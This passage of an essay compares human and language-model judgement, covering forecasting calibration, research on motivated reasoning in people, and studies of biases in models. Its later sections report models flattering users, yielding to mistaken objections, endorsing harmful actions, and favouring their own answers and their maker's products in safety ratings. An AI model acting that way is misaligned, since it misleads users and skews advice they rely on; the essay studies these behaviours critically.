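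Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has objected strongly to how ForecastBench compares superforecasters with language models. The company's *Not So Fast* likens the human side to runners who left the track two years ago. In its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters add that many questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where fast access to data matters more than judgement, and that with so many AI entries, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. The company has a commercial interest, but the last point is statistically sound. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board in March 2026, but only one still did in April, after more questions had resolved.

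On questions from prediction markets, Good Judgment put the superforecasters' Brier score that spring at about 0.039 and the best AI system's at 0.059. This gap is harder to interpret than it looks, because ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how they would have scored by copying it. By 11 August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved market questions to judge, 442 did worse than the price, and none did reliably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The two that came closest were the superforecaster median and an AI system called Cassi. Differences in score on these questions therefore largely reflect how much each forecaster worsened the market's forecast.

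The human standard is also demanding. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 post pointed out that it compares a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any particular member. A model that matched the crowd would probably be better than most superforecasters in it. Results from Metaculus, a forecasting site, are less favourable to AI. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of eleven analyses, professional forecasters there remain ahead of automated ones, which come close to the combined forecast of the site's users.

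### Where the studies agree and why they conflict

On quizzes and reasoning problems, both people and models are usually overconfident, but they are more likely to be right when they are more confident. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* largely agrees and calls the link between confidence and correctness modest in both. The hard-easy effect also appears in both, and Michael and colleagues found it in a study that tested only models. The studies disagree most about whether people's or models' confidence better indicates which answers are wrong.

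| Study | People | Newest models | Whose confidence better separated right from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Online participants | o1 | The three best models, slightly |
| Cash and colleagues, football games | Human forecasters | ChatGPT, Bard | No reliable difference |
| Sung and colleagues | Experienced quiz players | GPT-4o | People, on most measures |
| Sehwag and colleagues | Scientists | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 | People, by a wide margin |
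| ffrench-Constant and colleagues | One volunteer | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | The volunteer, narrowly |

The results differ partly because the studies tested different people. People did best when they were specialists or experienced competitors, and worst when they were online participants answering questions drawn from Wikidata. Sung and colleagues found large differences even among experienced players, and warn that the result of comparing people with models can depend on who takes part.

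Progress in the models also accounts for some of it. On the 200 questions that ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote, successive versions of Claude Opus had Brier scores of 0.191, 0.149 and 0.103. The volunteer tied with the last version and would have easily beaten the first. An accurate study of an older model could therefore be a poor guide to a newer one. But newer models aren't reliably better calibrated, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was among the most recent models in the test and had the worst score.

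Neither explanation covers Claude Opus 4.5, which appears in two of the studies. On the multiple-choice questions, its confidence was somewhat informative, and its Brier score was better than if it had stated its average accuracy every time. When the models predicted the outcomes of experiments, their confidence didn't help identify the right predictions. Recognizing that a question about a kiosk in Madrid is unanswerable, or that a calculation has worked out, is fairly easy, but judging which of two plausible experimental results is more likely takes knowledge of how such experiments usually go. The scientists had an advantage in this that greater accuracy alone didn't give the models.

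## Motivated reasoning and self-serving bias in people

The scientists who predicted experimental results in SciPredict were judging other people's work, so they had little reason to hope for a particular result. A scientist predicting the outcome of her own experiment does have a reason, and so does a lawyer estimating a client's chances. People often take advice from someone who prefers one answer, and the argument from human fallibility starts from the claim that such advisers err toward the answer they prefer.

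### What counts as motivated reasoning

The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the standard account of motivated reasoning in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right conclusion whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular conclusion. Kunda called reasoning under either goal motivated, but many writers now use "motivated reasoning" only for the directional kind.

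A father might say that his daughter played well in a football match when she played badly. If he mistook another girl for her, he has made an ordinary error, which could as easily have made her seem worse than she was. If he knows she played badly and wants to cheer her up, he is lying. If he remembers her two good passes, forgets the rest, and sincerely concludes that she played well, he is engaged in motivated reasoning.

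Confirmation bias, unlike motivated reasoning, is the tendency to favour what one already believes, whether or not the belief is welcome. A hypochondriac who takes every headache as further proof of a brain tumour shows confirmation bias toward a conclusion he dreads. The two are hard to separate in practice because people often already believe what they would like to be true.

Kunda argued that people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. In her account, they reach that conclusion "only to the extent that reason permits", and they accept the unwelcome one if they can't build the case.

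### How a wish affects a conclusion

A student who wants to believe that she will do well at university can search her memory for past successes and find some. She may also come up with a theory, such as that her stubbornness will help her study. The memories may all be true, but she doesn't notice that she would have found different ones, and perhaps come up with the opposite theory, if she had wanted the opposite conclusion. Kunda says that such people keep an "illusion of objectivity".

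People also examine unwelcome evidence more critically than welcome evidence. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each side thought the study it agreed with was better conducted. In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez had students dip a strip of paper in their own saliva, supposedly to test for an enzyme, and the strip never changed colour. Students who believed this meant they had a deficiency took longer to accept the result and repeated the test more often than students who believed it meant they were healthy.

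Stopping the search at a convenient moment can bias a conclusion even if the person treats every piece of evidence fairly. Suppose each article is equally likely to favour either side. A reader stops if the first article favours her side. Otherwise she reads a second and accepts its conclusion. She will end up on her own side 75 percent of the time. If she also reads a third article when the first two oppose her side, this rises to 87.5 percent.

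These biases mostly seem to affect how people take evidence in. Kunda describes experiments by Philip Tetlock in which people who expected to justify their judgements to others were less biased if they knew this before they saw the evidence, but not if they learned it afterwards. Wanting to be accurate helps only people who have a better way of reasoning available. In another experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions thought harder and as a result gave more weight to irrelevant information.

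### One accident file, two sides

The best evidence that a person's position can bias their judgement comes from a series of experiments about a traffic accident. In 1993 George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and colleagues gave 80 undergraduates and 80 law students a file adapted from a real lawsuit in Texas. A motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000, and the evidence of fault was ambiguous. The researchers randomly assigned each student the role of plaintiff or defendant and told both sides that they had the same file. The students then guessed how much a judge had awarded and said what settlement would be fair.

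*Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reports a study in which plaintiffs guessed an award $14,527 higher than defendants did and put a fair settlement $17,709 higher. The actual award was only $30,560. Each side also remembered more of the arguments in its own favour. Pairs whose guesses were further apart took longer to settle and were more likely to fail to reach a settlement.

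That correlation doesn't show that the bias caused the failures, since stubborn people might both guess high and refuse to compromise. Babcock, Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer therefore varied the amount of bias in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Some participants learned their role before reading the file, while others learned it just before negotiating, after they had read the file and made their guesses. The economist David Autor explains the reasoning in his lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006): it should be easier to read a file in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate already made.

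The pairs had 30 minutes to settle and paid $5,000 each in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they never agreed, the judge's award applied. Each $10,000 in the case was worth one real dollar, and participants earned another dollar if their guess came within $5,000 of the award.

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) later tested a remedy. They gave everyone their role first but asked half of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing. The figures for the 1995 experiment in this table come from a 1997 review by Babcock and Loewenstein.

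| | Plaintiffs' average guess minus defendants' | Pairs that failed to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1995: role known before reading | $18,555 | 28% |
| 1995: role known after reading and guessing | $6,936 | 6% |
| 1997: role known before reading | $21,783 | 35% |
| 1997: same, after listing own weaknesses | $4,676 | 4% |

The $6,936 gap can't be an effect of the role, because those participants guessed before they had one. It gives an idea of how large a difference chance can produce with groups of this size.

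The apparently large effect of listing weaknesses is based on small samples: the percentages represent 9 of 26 pairs and 1 of 23. The instructions also told plaintiffs that awards are often lower than they expect, and defendants that awards are often higher, so some participants may have responded to that information rather than to listing weaknesses. But Babcock and colleagues had earlier found that telling people about the bias made no difference. Those people expected their opponent to be biased and seemed to think they were immune themselves.

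Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who knew their role before reading again settled less often, but the effect was substantially smaller. Hippel and Hoeppner consider the replication successful, although their analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. The 1995 experiment probably overestimated how many negotiations fail because of the bias, but the evidence that the bias exists doesn't depend on this one comparison.

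### Why random roles make strong evidence

Real lawyers are also too optimistic about their own cases, but they often choose their clients and may take a case because they already think it is strong. When researchers assign the roles at random, the two groups have the same opinions, knowledge and temperament on average. If they read the same pages and still make different predictions, the difference must come from the role.

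Randomly assigning roles also lets researchers detect bias without knowing the right answer, which is unknown in most research on bias. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, points out that the evidence supports only one set of probabilities, so if two groups systematically differ, at least one of them must be wrong. The comparison doesn't show whether the plaintiffs, the defendants, or both are biased.

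Bluffing is an unlikely explanation too. In *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* (2014), a review of these experiments, Claudia Landeo notes that participants knew their opponents would never see their guesses. Inflating a guess would have gained them nothing in the negotiation and could have cost them the accuracy bonus.

Spamann found that even brief involvement in a case can bias people's judgment of it. He had his law students argue an insider-trading case, United States v. Newman, in groups of three, with one student arguing for the government, one for Newman and one acting as the judge. Among the 391 students with usable data, over half of those who argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with less than a fifth of those who argued for Newman. The students playing judges were in between. In most semesters, the students had received their roles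 no more than half an hour before a ten-minute argument. In two semesters, Spamann reminded half the students, before they made their predictions, that he now wanted the opinion of a neutral observer. The reminder made no detectable difference, which fits Tetlock's finding that a motive to be accurate does little once people have taken in the evidence.

It is less certain that the students' wishes caused this bias. They had nothing to gain from believing in their side once the argument was over, so Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning". A student who has spent half an hour thinking up arguments for the government will think of those arguments first, even if she doesn't care who wins. Stark and Milyavsky mention an experiment by Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner in which an offer of 100 euros for an accurate prediction also failed to reduce the bias. With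 that much to gain from accuracy, the participants presumably weren't knowingly indulging a wish. A lawyer's overoptimistic advice to a client is equally wrong whether the optimism comes from hope or from practice in arguing the case.

### Practising lawyers

Stark and Milyavsky tested 468 students from twelve American law schools on a version of the accident case, this time as lawyers for the two sides. Students who disliked uncertainty and preferred quick, definite answers were more biased. Listing the weaknesses of the case reduced the bias in their predictions of the award but not in their views of what was fair. The students could apparently recognize that a judge might disagree with them without concluding that the judge would be right.

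Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues tried a similar remedy on lawyers in their real cases in 2010, and it failed. They suggested that people with more at stake may resist it more. Randall Kiser and colleagues studied about 2,000 California civil cases that went to trial, and found that 61 percent of plaintiffs had rejected an offer at least as good as what they won. Defendants made the corresponding mistake in only 24 percent of cases, but it cost them $1.14 million on average, compared with $43,100 for plaintiffs. The lawyers' years of experience made no difference to the error rate. These figures can't establish how biased lawyers are in general, because cases tend to reach trial when someone has been too optimistic. Even lawyers whose errors were random would look overoptimistic in a sample of trials.

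### What the meta-analyses found

Three large meta-analyses, each combining the results of many studies into an average effect, cover different forms of self-serving bias. They report differences in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers normally vary. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

In 2004 Amy Mezulis and colleagues combined 266 studies of how people explain good and bad events in their lives. People tended to credit their successes to their own lasting qualities and blame their failures on circumstances, with an average effect size of 0.96. The effect size was 1.05 in American samples, 0.30 in Asian samples, and 0.21 among people with depression.

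In 2020, Ethan Zell and colleagues combined 291 samples, with more than 950,000 participants in total, to study the better-than-average effect, the tendency to rate oneself above one's average peer. The average gap between people's ratings of themselves and of their peers was 0.78 standard deviations. If these gaps follow a bell curve, about 78 percent of people rate themselves higher. The effect was larger for personality traits than for abilities, perhaps because people can more easily stay convinced of their honesty than of their skill at chess.

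Both effects may have causes other than vanity. Kunda recounts how critics in the 1970s explained self-serving attributions without any motive. They argued that people usually expect to succeed, so it makes sense for them to look for an outside cause when they fail. Moore and Healy's participants placed themselves below others on hard quizzes, which vanity alone wouldn't predict.

In 2019, Ditto and colleagues combined 51 experiments on partisan bias, with over 18,000 participants. In a typical experiment, people judge one of two versions of a study or policy that differ only in which political side they favour. People judged the same information more favourably when it suited their politics, with a correlation of 0.245, or a difference of roughly 0.5 standard deviations. At that size, a participant judging congenial information would give a higher rating than one judging uncongenial information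 about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no bias. The bias was almost the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255).

### When distrust of unwelcome evidence is reasonable

Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in 2020 that many experiments of this kind can't distinguish motivated reasoning from reasonable inference. Political opponents differ in what they already believe as well as in what they want to be true. Someone who has good reason to think that a policy works also has some reason to doubt a source that says it doesn't.

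Suppose one person thinks there is a 0.8 probability that a policy is effective, and another thinks there is a 0.2 probability. A source says that the policy fails. Both people give the source a 0.5 probability of being reliable. A reliable source is right 90 percent of the time, and an unreliable one 50 percent of the time.

For the first person, a reliable source could say "fails" either because the policy works and the source has made a mistake, or because the policy really does fail and the source is right. The probability is

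$$0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.26$$

An unreliable source would say "fails" with probability 0.5 either way. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, the first person should now think the source reliable with probability

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.26}{0.5 \times 0.26 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.34$$

For the second person, the 0.26 becomes 0.74, and the same calculation gives about 0.60.

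| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Policy is effective, before the report | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Source is reliable, before the report | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Source is reliable, after the report | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Policy is effective, after the report | 0.63 | 0.10 |

The two people began with the same opinion of the source and now disagree about it. Researchers usually take this kind of disagreement as a sign of partisan bias, even though neither person here cares whether the policy works.

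The calculation also limits this defence. The first person may distrust the report, but she still has to lower her confidence in the policy from 0.80 to 0.63. If a second source of the same kind then reports that the policy works, the two reports cancel out and both people return to their original opinions. In the death-penalty experiment, by contrast, students who had read one study on each side said their views had become more extreme. The simple calculation doesn't allow for that. However, the students were describing their own change of mind, and later researchers who measured opinions more directly found less polarisation.

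The objection also leaves out how the first person arrived at 0.8. If she got there by reading only what she liked for years, her distrust of the source is a reasonable inference, but from a belief that motivated reasoning produced.

The accident experiments avoid Tappin and colleagues' objection because a coin toss decided who was a plaintiff and who was a defendant, so the roles couldn't depend on people's prior beliefs. But the objection applies to much of the evidence on politics, since researchers can't randomly assign people to be liberals. The figure of 0.5 standard deviations therefore probably reflects both motivated reasoning and ordinary inference from different beliefs, in unknown proportions.

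### Experiments that separate wishes from beliefs

In a study published in 2024, the economist Michael Thaler asked Americans for estimates on politically charged subjects, such as crime and immigration. Each participant gave a number that she thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. She then received a message that the answer was higher or lower than her number. The message came from one of two sources, one whose messages were always true and one whose messages were always false, and she estimated how likely it was to have come from the first.

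Each participant had stated a midpoint, and she thought the answer was equally likely to be above or below it. She should therefore have expected the truthful source and the lying source to say "higher" equally often, so the message gave her no information about which source had sent it. Yet people trusted the source more when the message favoured their political party. Prior beliefs can't explain this, provided that people reported their true midpoints. Someone who privately thought the answer was probably higher than her stated midpoint would have some reason to trust a message saying "higher".

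Another approach is to change people's motives without changing their beliefs. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026), which reports experiments on language models, also summarises four political studies of this kind with 8,558 human participants. In one, by Toby Bolsen and colleagues, some people learned before giving their opinion of an energy law that they would have to justify their party affiliation, and they agreed with their party more than a control group did. Asking people to justify their opinion of the law, which should encourage accuracy, didn't change their opinions compared with the control group. In another study, people moved toward their party's position on oil drilling and immigration only when they read that the parties were sharply divided. That result is harder to interpret, because news of a sharp division is also information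 about the issue.

Researchers can test whether people believe what they say by paying them for correct answers. John Bullock and colleagues reported in 2015 that small payments cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions by more than half. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore came from people giving answers that favored their party without believing them, which is closer to lying than to motivated reasoning. Steve Rathje and colleagues found a smaller effect in 2023. In four experiments with 3,364 Americans, paying people to judge correctly whether news headlines were true reduced partisan bias by about 30 percent.

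The bias that remains when people are paid is presumably sincere, but it could come from different prior beliefs. Payment therefore addresses a different objection than Thaler's design does. Together with the failure of the 100 euros in Engel and Glöckner's experiment, these results suggest that money can stop people from saying what they don't believe but does much less to correct a one-sided search they haven't noticed.

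### Whether skill with numbers makes the bias worse

In an experiment published in 2017, Dan Kahan and colleagues reported that people who reason well are more biased than those who reason less well. They showed 1,111 American adults a small table of results for a skin cream.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Didn't use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The rash improved in only 75 percent of the people who used the cream, compared with 84 percent of those who didn't, but the cream seems to work at first glance because 223 is by far the largest number. Other participants saw the same four numbers as counts of cities, grouped by whether they had banned carrying concealed handguns and whether crime had gone down or up. The researchers also swapped the column headings for half of the participants, so that the correct answer favoured the other side.

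People who were good with numbers did better than others on the skin-cream version, whatever the correct answer was. On the gun version, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. The most numerate people were about 45 percentage points more likely to get the gun version right when the answer suited their politics than when it didn't, compared with about 25 points for the least numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively, to defend their group's position.

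A less damning explanation is that numerate people save their effort for results that surprise them. The table gives a wrong first impression, and finding that out takes effort. A person who expects gun bans to reduce crime, and whose first impression is that this one didn't, has a sensible reason to check the figures. If she is numerate, she will find her mistake. A person whose first impression matches her expectations has less reason to check. Numerate people could then become more divided without trying to protect anyone's position.

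Later studies of this finding have had mixed results. Matthew Nurse and Will Grant reported a similar pattern in Australia in 2020, using figures about climate change. But in a preregistered replication published in 2021, Emil Persson and colleagues did not find that more numerate people were more biased. This evidence supports the more cautious conclusion that skill with numbers doesn't reliably protect people from the bias, but not the popular claim that intelligence makes people more partisan.

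### How large and how general the bias is

In the American accident experiments, knowing their role from the start widened the gap between the two sides' predictions by $14,500 to $21,800, or roughly half to 70 percent of the actual award. That is a large error for someone deciding whether to accept an offer. The smaller effect in Hippel and Hoeppner's replication suggests these figures are toward the upper end of what to expect. In politics the average effect is moderate, and some of it is reasonable inference. The effects on how people see themselves are the largest, but researchers have done the least to rule out other causes for them.

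The bias is widespread, but its strength varies. It affects liberals and conservatives about equally, and it appears in both law students and practising lawyers, but the tendency to take credit for success is much weaker in Asian samples than in American ones. The bias also depends on how open the facts are to interpretation. In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had people negotiate in a simulated labour dispute, where failure to agree led to a costly strike. The two sides disagreed more about what was fair when they had more background information, and pairs with a larger bias had longer strikes. This fits Kunda's view that people need a respectable argument for what they want to believe, since more information gives them more arguments to choose from.

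The evidence that people err in ways that suit them is therefore strong for ambiguous questions in which they have a stake, and much weaker for plain matters of fact. When people do err this way, the direction of the error is often predictable, so others can allow for it. For example, a client who knows that her lawyer is probably too optimistic can ask about the weaknesses of the case, or pay for a second opinion from someone who has never argued it.

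## Whether language models favour conclusions for reasons other than evidence

A client can guess which way her lawyer's errors lean because she knows what he stands to gain. A language model earns no fee and belongs to no party, so it is less obvious why its errors should lean any way at all. They often do, but "the model is biased" can mean at least three things:

1. The model's answers tilt toward a conclusion for reasons unrelated to the evidence.
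2. Training rewarded the tilt.
3. The model wants the conclusion.

To test whether a model favours a conclusion for reasons other than evidence, researchers keep the evidence fixed, change something that shouldn't matter, such as the user's politics, and see whether the answer changes. They don't need a theory of how the model works to do this. To show that training rewarded the bias, they have to examine the training itself, and ideally change the reward and see whether the bias changes too.

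It is much harder to establish that a model wants a conclusion to be true. Kunda's student could reach the belief she wanted in more than one way. A model would show similar evidence if it kept reaching the same conclusion in new ways when researchers blocked the old ones, or if it habitually checked evidence against a conclusion it favoured more closely than evidence for it.

A bias can harm a user even if no motive causes it. If a bathroom scale reads two kilos light, its owner will always underestimate her weight. A motive would make errors easier to predict in new situations. Someone who knows what a lawyer wants can guess how he will err in a case he has never seen before, but knowing that a scale reads light doesn't help predict the errors of another device, such as a kitchen timer.

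### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the best-documented bias of this kind in language models. It is their closest equivalent to wishful thinking, but the model favours what the user wants to be true. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 450 short news items about American policy, each containing evidence for both the left's position and the right's. In one item, stricter air-quality standards led to 22 percent more investment in renewable energy projects and 12 percent higher compliance costs for factories.

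The models had to give an opinion on each item. Sometimes the prompt described the user as a member of one of nine political groups, sometimes it included a paragraph in which the user took a side, and sometimes it did both or neither. Three judge models scored the answers from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

All 13 models moved toward the politics the user's label suggested, even when the user had expressed no opinion. The gap between shifts to the right and to the left was 15.8 points for Kimi K2.5 and 4.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. Most models also moved toward an opinion the user stated, and Llama moved the most (10.3 points), but Kimi K2.5 moved away from it. Models that responded more to labels generally responded less to opinions.

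When a user labelled "Committed Conservative" argued for a left-leaning position, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B both moved almost 7 points to the right. This is hard to explain as sycophancy, in the sense of pleasing the user, because the user had just argued the opposite. These models seem instead to associate certain positions with certain kinds of people and write what fits the label.

A label also produces fewer visible signs of slant than an opinion does. Answers left out one side's facts 9 percent of the time when the prompt contained neither, 20 percent when it gave a label, and 28 percent when the user stated an opinion. A user who has mentioned her background but not her views may therefore get a slanted answer that looks balanced.

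The exact sizes of these shifts are uncertain because two of the three judges were also among the models tested, and the judges' scores had a correlation of only 0.63 with people's in a check of 100 answers. The instructions also described the task as an analysis for a user with the given background, so tailoring the analysis could be a reasonable way to follow them. Since policy opinions have no correct answer, the experiment can't show that users ended up with false beliefs.

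In 2025 Aaron Fanous and colleagues asked three leading models of the time questions about mathematics and medicine, then objected to their answers. The models gave way in 58 percent of cases. They changed a wrong answer to a right one in 44 percent of all cases, and a right answer to a wrong one in 15 percent. Giving way usually improved the answer, but only because the researchers' objections were so often correct. When a user mistakenly objects to a right answer, giving way can only make it worse.

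People flatter each other too, so models' flattery should be compared with theirs. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that eleven models endorsed what users had done about 50 percent more often than people did, including in cases that involved deception or harm to others. That figure is an average over particular kinds of requests for advice, and a close friend might be as indulgent as a model. Still, it suggests that on this kind of question models are more biased towards approval than the people a user might otherwise have asked.

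There is good evidence that training rewards sycophancy. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed the human ratings that developers use for post-training and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Something close to an experiment followed in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o praise users so lavishly that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other rewards that had kept sycophancy in check. The company had changed several things at once, so this explanation is not certain, but sycophancy did increase when the reward for pleasing users increased.

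If agreeable answers get higher ratings, training makes them more likely, just as it makes grammatical answers more likely. This can happen even if the model doesn't want anyone's approval.

### Repeating political experiments on models

Researchers can also test models for motivated reasoning directly, by giving them the experiments that revealed it in people. Pate and colleagues gave ten models the texts and questions from the four political studies in the previous section, including the cues meant to make people loyal to their party or careful about accuracy. They assigned the models no identity. They then compared how support for a policy varied across the experimental conditions in people and in models. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 if ordering the conditions by support gives the same order for both, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

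Only three of the models gave enough answers in all four studies.

| | Energy law | Fracking and nanotubes | Oil drilling and immigration | Tax cuts and education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.53 | 0.50 | −0.26 | 0.19 |
| o3-mini | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

Pate and colleagues found no strong positive correlation for any model and concluded that the models don't mimic human motivated reasoning. But 18 of the 40 combinations of model and study are missing, because the researchers left a model out of a study if its non-response rate exceeded 10% in any condition. Claude Haiku 4.5 is missing from all four studies. The gaps aren't random, since the rate at which three of the models declined to answer in the energy study varied with the motivational cue they received. Most of the ten models were also small, low-cost versions, so the results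 may not carry over to the strongest models.

Even a complete table would not show whether the models were biased. A model without a party has no affiliation to justify, so a cue about justifying one unsurprisingly didn't affect it as it did people. The measure also can't detect a political lean that stays constant across cues. A model that rated every left-wing policy a point too high, whatever the cue, would be biased but would not resemble the human pattern.

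Some studies show signs of such constant leans. Pate and colleagues compared the models with Democrats where they could, because earlier studies had found that most models lean left. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), a study of Spanish politics, cites work in which 14 models were neutral to positive about the Socialist prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, and markedly negative about Santiago Abascal of the far-right party Vox. Politicians can deserve different assessments, so a difference in sentiment doesn't prove bias. However, the experiments that Pate and colleagues ran would not have detected such a difference.

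They also checked whether support for a policy followed the ratings of the arguments for and against it. In two studies, the correlation was 0.79 and 0.90 for people, compared with 0.67 and 0.66 for o3-mini and generally lower for the other models. People's closer fit could mean that they based their support on the arguments, but it could also mean that they decided first and then rated the arguments to match.

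Models interpret evidence differently when researchers assign them a political identity. In 2025 Saloni Dash and colleagues told eight models to answer as, for example, a Democrat or a Republican, and gave them the gun-control table that Kahan and colleagues had shown people. The models with political identities were up to 90 percent more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited the assigned party. Instructions meant to remove the bias mostly failed.

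The experiment shows that a model can reproduce partisan bias on request, but it doesn't establish that models reason in a motivated way once they have a side. Someone who asks a model to answer as a Republican is asking for an imitation, and an accurate imitation of a partisan includes the partisan's mistakes. This ability matters to companies that give their chatbots a personality and to researchers who use models in place of survey respondents, but much less to someone who asks an ordinary question. The imitation is also unreliable. Pate and colleagues gave some models demographic profiles in the fracking and nanotube study and still didn't get the human pattern.

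An assigned identity also doesn't protect against sycophancy. Fu and colleagues found that giving five models political identities changed the models' starting positions but had little effect on how far a user could push them.

### Favouring its own answers

A preference for their own work is the bias in models most likely to deserve the name "self-serving". In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six models a multiple-choice question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They put the same answer in the assistant's part of the conversation in one version, as if the model had given it, and in the user's part in the other.

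The models were more confident in answers that appeared as their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers measured confidence from token probabilities, 18 points when the models wrote a percentage, and nearly 27 points when they chose from phrases such as "somewhat high" (the paper's abstract gives this last figure as "up to 26%"). Across models and measures, the difference ranged from under 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 46 points for Qwen3 30B.

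Sycophancy would predict the reverse, with the models deferring to the user's answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the effect "ownership bias", but their design suggests that the models favoured whatever answer appeared in the assistant's part of the conversation, regardless of who had produced it. They placed each of the four options there in turn, so at least three were answers the model would not have chosen.

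A model could learn to favour its own answers from its training examples, without any regard for itself. Developers pick good answers for the assistant's part of a conversation, while the user's part contains questions, guesses and mistakes. Text in the assistant's part is therefore more often right, and a model trained on such conversations would learn to expect that. One could test this explanation by putting an answer in the assistant's part but attributing it to somebody else. The model's confidence would stay high if it depended on the answer's position, and fall if it depended on whose answer it was.

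The effect still makes a model bad at checking its own work. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking how likely it is to be right. Doing so reduced calibration error for nearly every model and measure, but partly because of the experiment's set-up. One option in four was right, so average confidence should have been 25 percent, and almost anything that lowered it would have helped.

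In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) make the strongest case that models favour themselves. They gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and had them write one of two names, such as "GPT" or "Claude", beside each word. This table shows how often GPT-4o's choices favoured GPT, where 50 percent means no preference.

| | GPT against Claude | GPT against Gemini |
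|---|---|---|
| Public website | 90% | 98% |
| Developer access, no identity given | 51% | 53% |
| Instruction says it is ChatGPT | 91% | 94% |
| Instruction says it is the rival | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Hidden instructions on the public website probably give the model its name. Developer access had no such instructions, and the preference disappeared there. It returned when the researchers supplied the model's name and reversed when they supplied a rival's. The effect also extended to "Kingo", a model the researchers had made up.

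The same label also affected practical advice. Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the safety of a hospital chatbot on a seven-point scale. When the instructions identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, it gave 4.77 to a chatbot built on GPT and 4.61 to one built on Gemini. When the instructions identified it as Gemini, it gave the GPT chatbot 4.57 and the Gemini chatbot 5.12. These differences are small, but they might sway a hospital choosing between two similar products.

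Lehr and colleagues argue that this effect is more than a reaction to a name or role-play. Telling the model "You are not ChatGPT" didn't make it more favourable to ChatGPT, and telling the models to be neutral barely reduced the effect. They also stress that their results don't imply sentience or a human sense of self.

Their controls rule out mere exposure to the name, but are less convincing at ruling out learned habits of speech. People who write "I am" or "we are" mostly go on to speak well of whatever follows, and companies train their chatbots to be polite about the companies' products. A model that has learned this pattern will apply it to whatever name it receives, and an instruction to be neutral may not undo it. Babcock and colleagues' participants, who were not acting, weren't helped by a warning about bias either.

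The preference reversed easily, which is further evidence against its coming from a desire. A person who had spent years at one company would not come to prefer its rival because a note said she worked there. Spamann's law students are a human parallel, though, because they soon favoured whichever side they had to argue, with nothing to gain from it.

### The charge of hypocrisy

A different kind of self-serving bias is condemning others for reasoning as one does oneself. Jack Cao, Max Kleiman-Weiner and Mahzarin Banaji found this in people in 2019. Their participants used the fact that most pilots are men when they estimated who was a pilot, but then judged a stranger to be unfair and unintelligent for making a similar inference about doctors.

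In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. The models judged whether a man or a woman was the pilot, before and after learning that one of them had spoken to air traffic control. After some unrelated questions, they read that a man and a woman had both performed surgery and that Person X thought the man was more likely to be a doctor. On scales from 1 to 7, people's median ratings of Person X were 3 to 4, while GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1.

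The models were certainly harsher than people, but it is doubtful that they were hypocritical. Let $p$ be the chance that someone is a doctor before anything is known about surgery, $D$ the share of doctors who perform surgery and $N$ the share of nurses who do. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a person who has performed surgery is a doctor is

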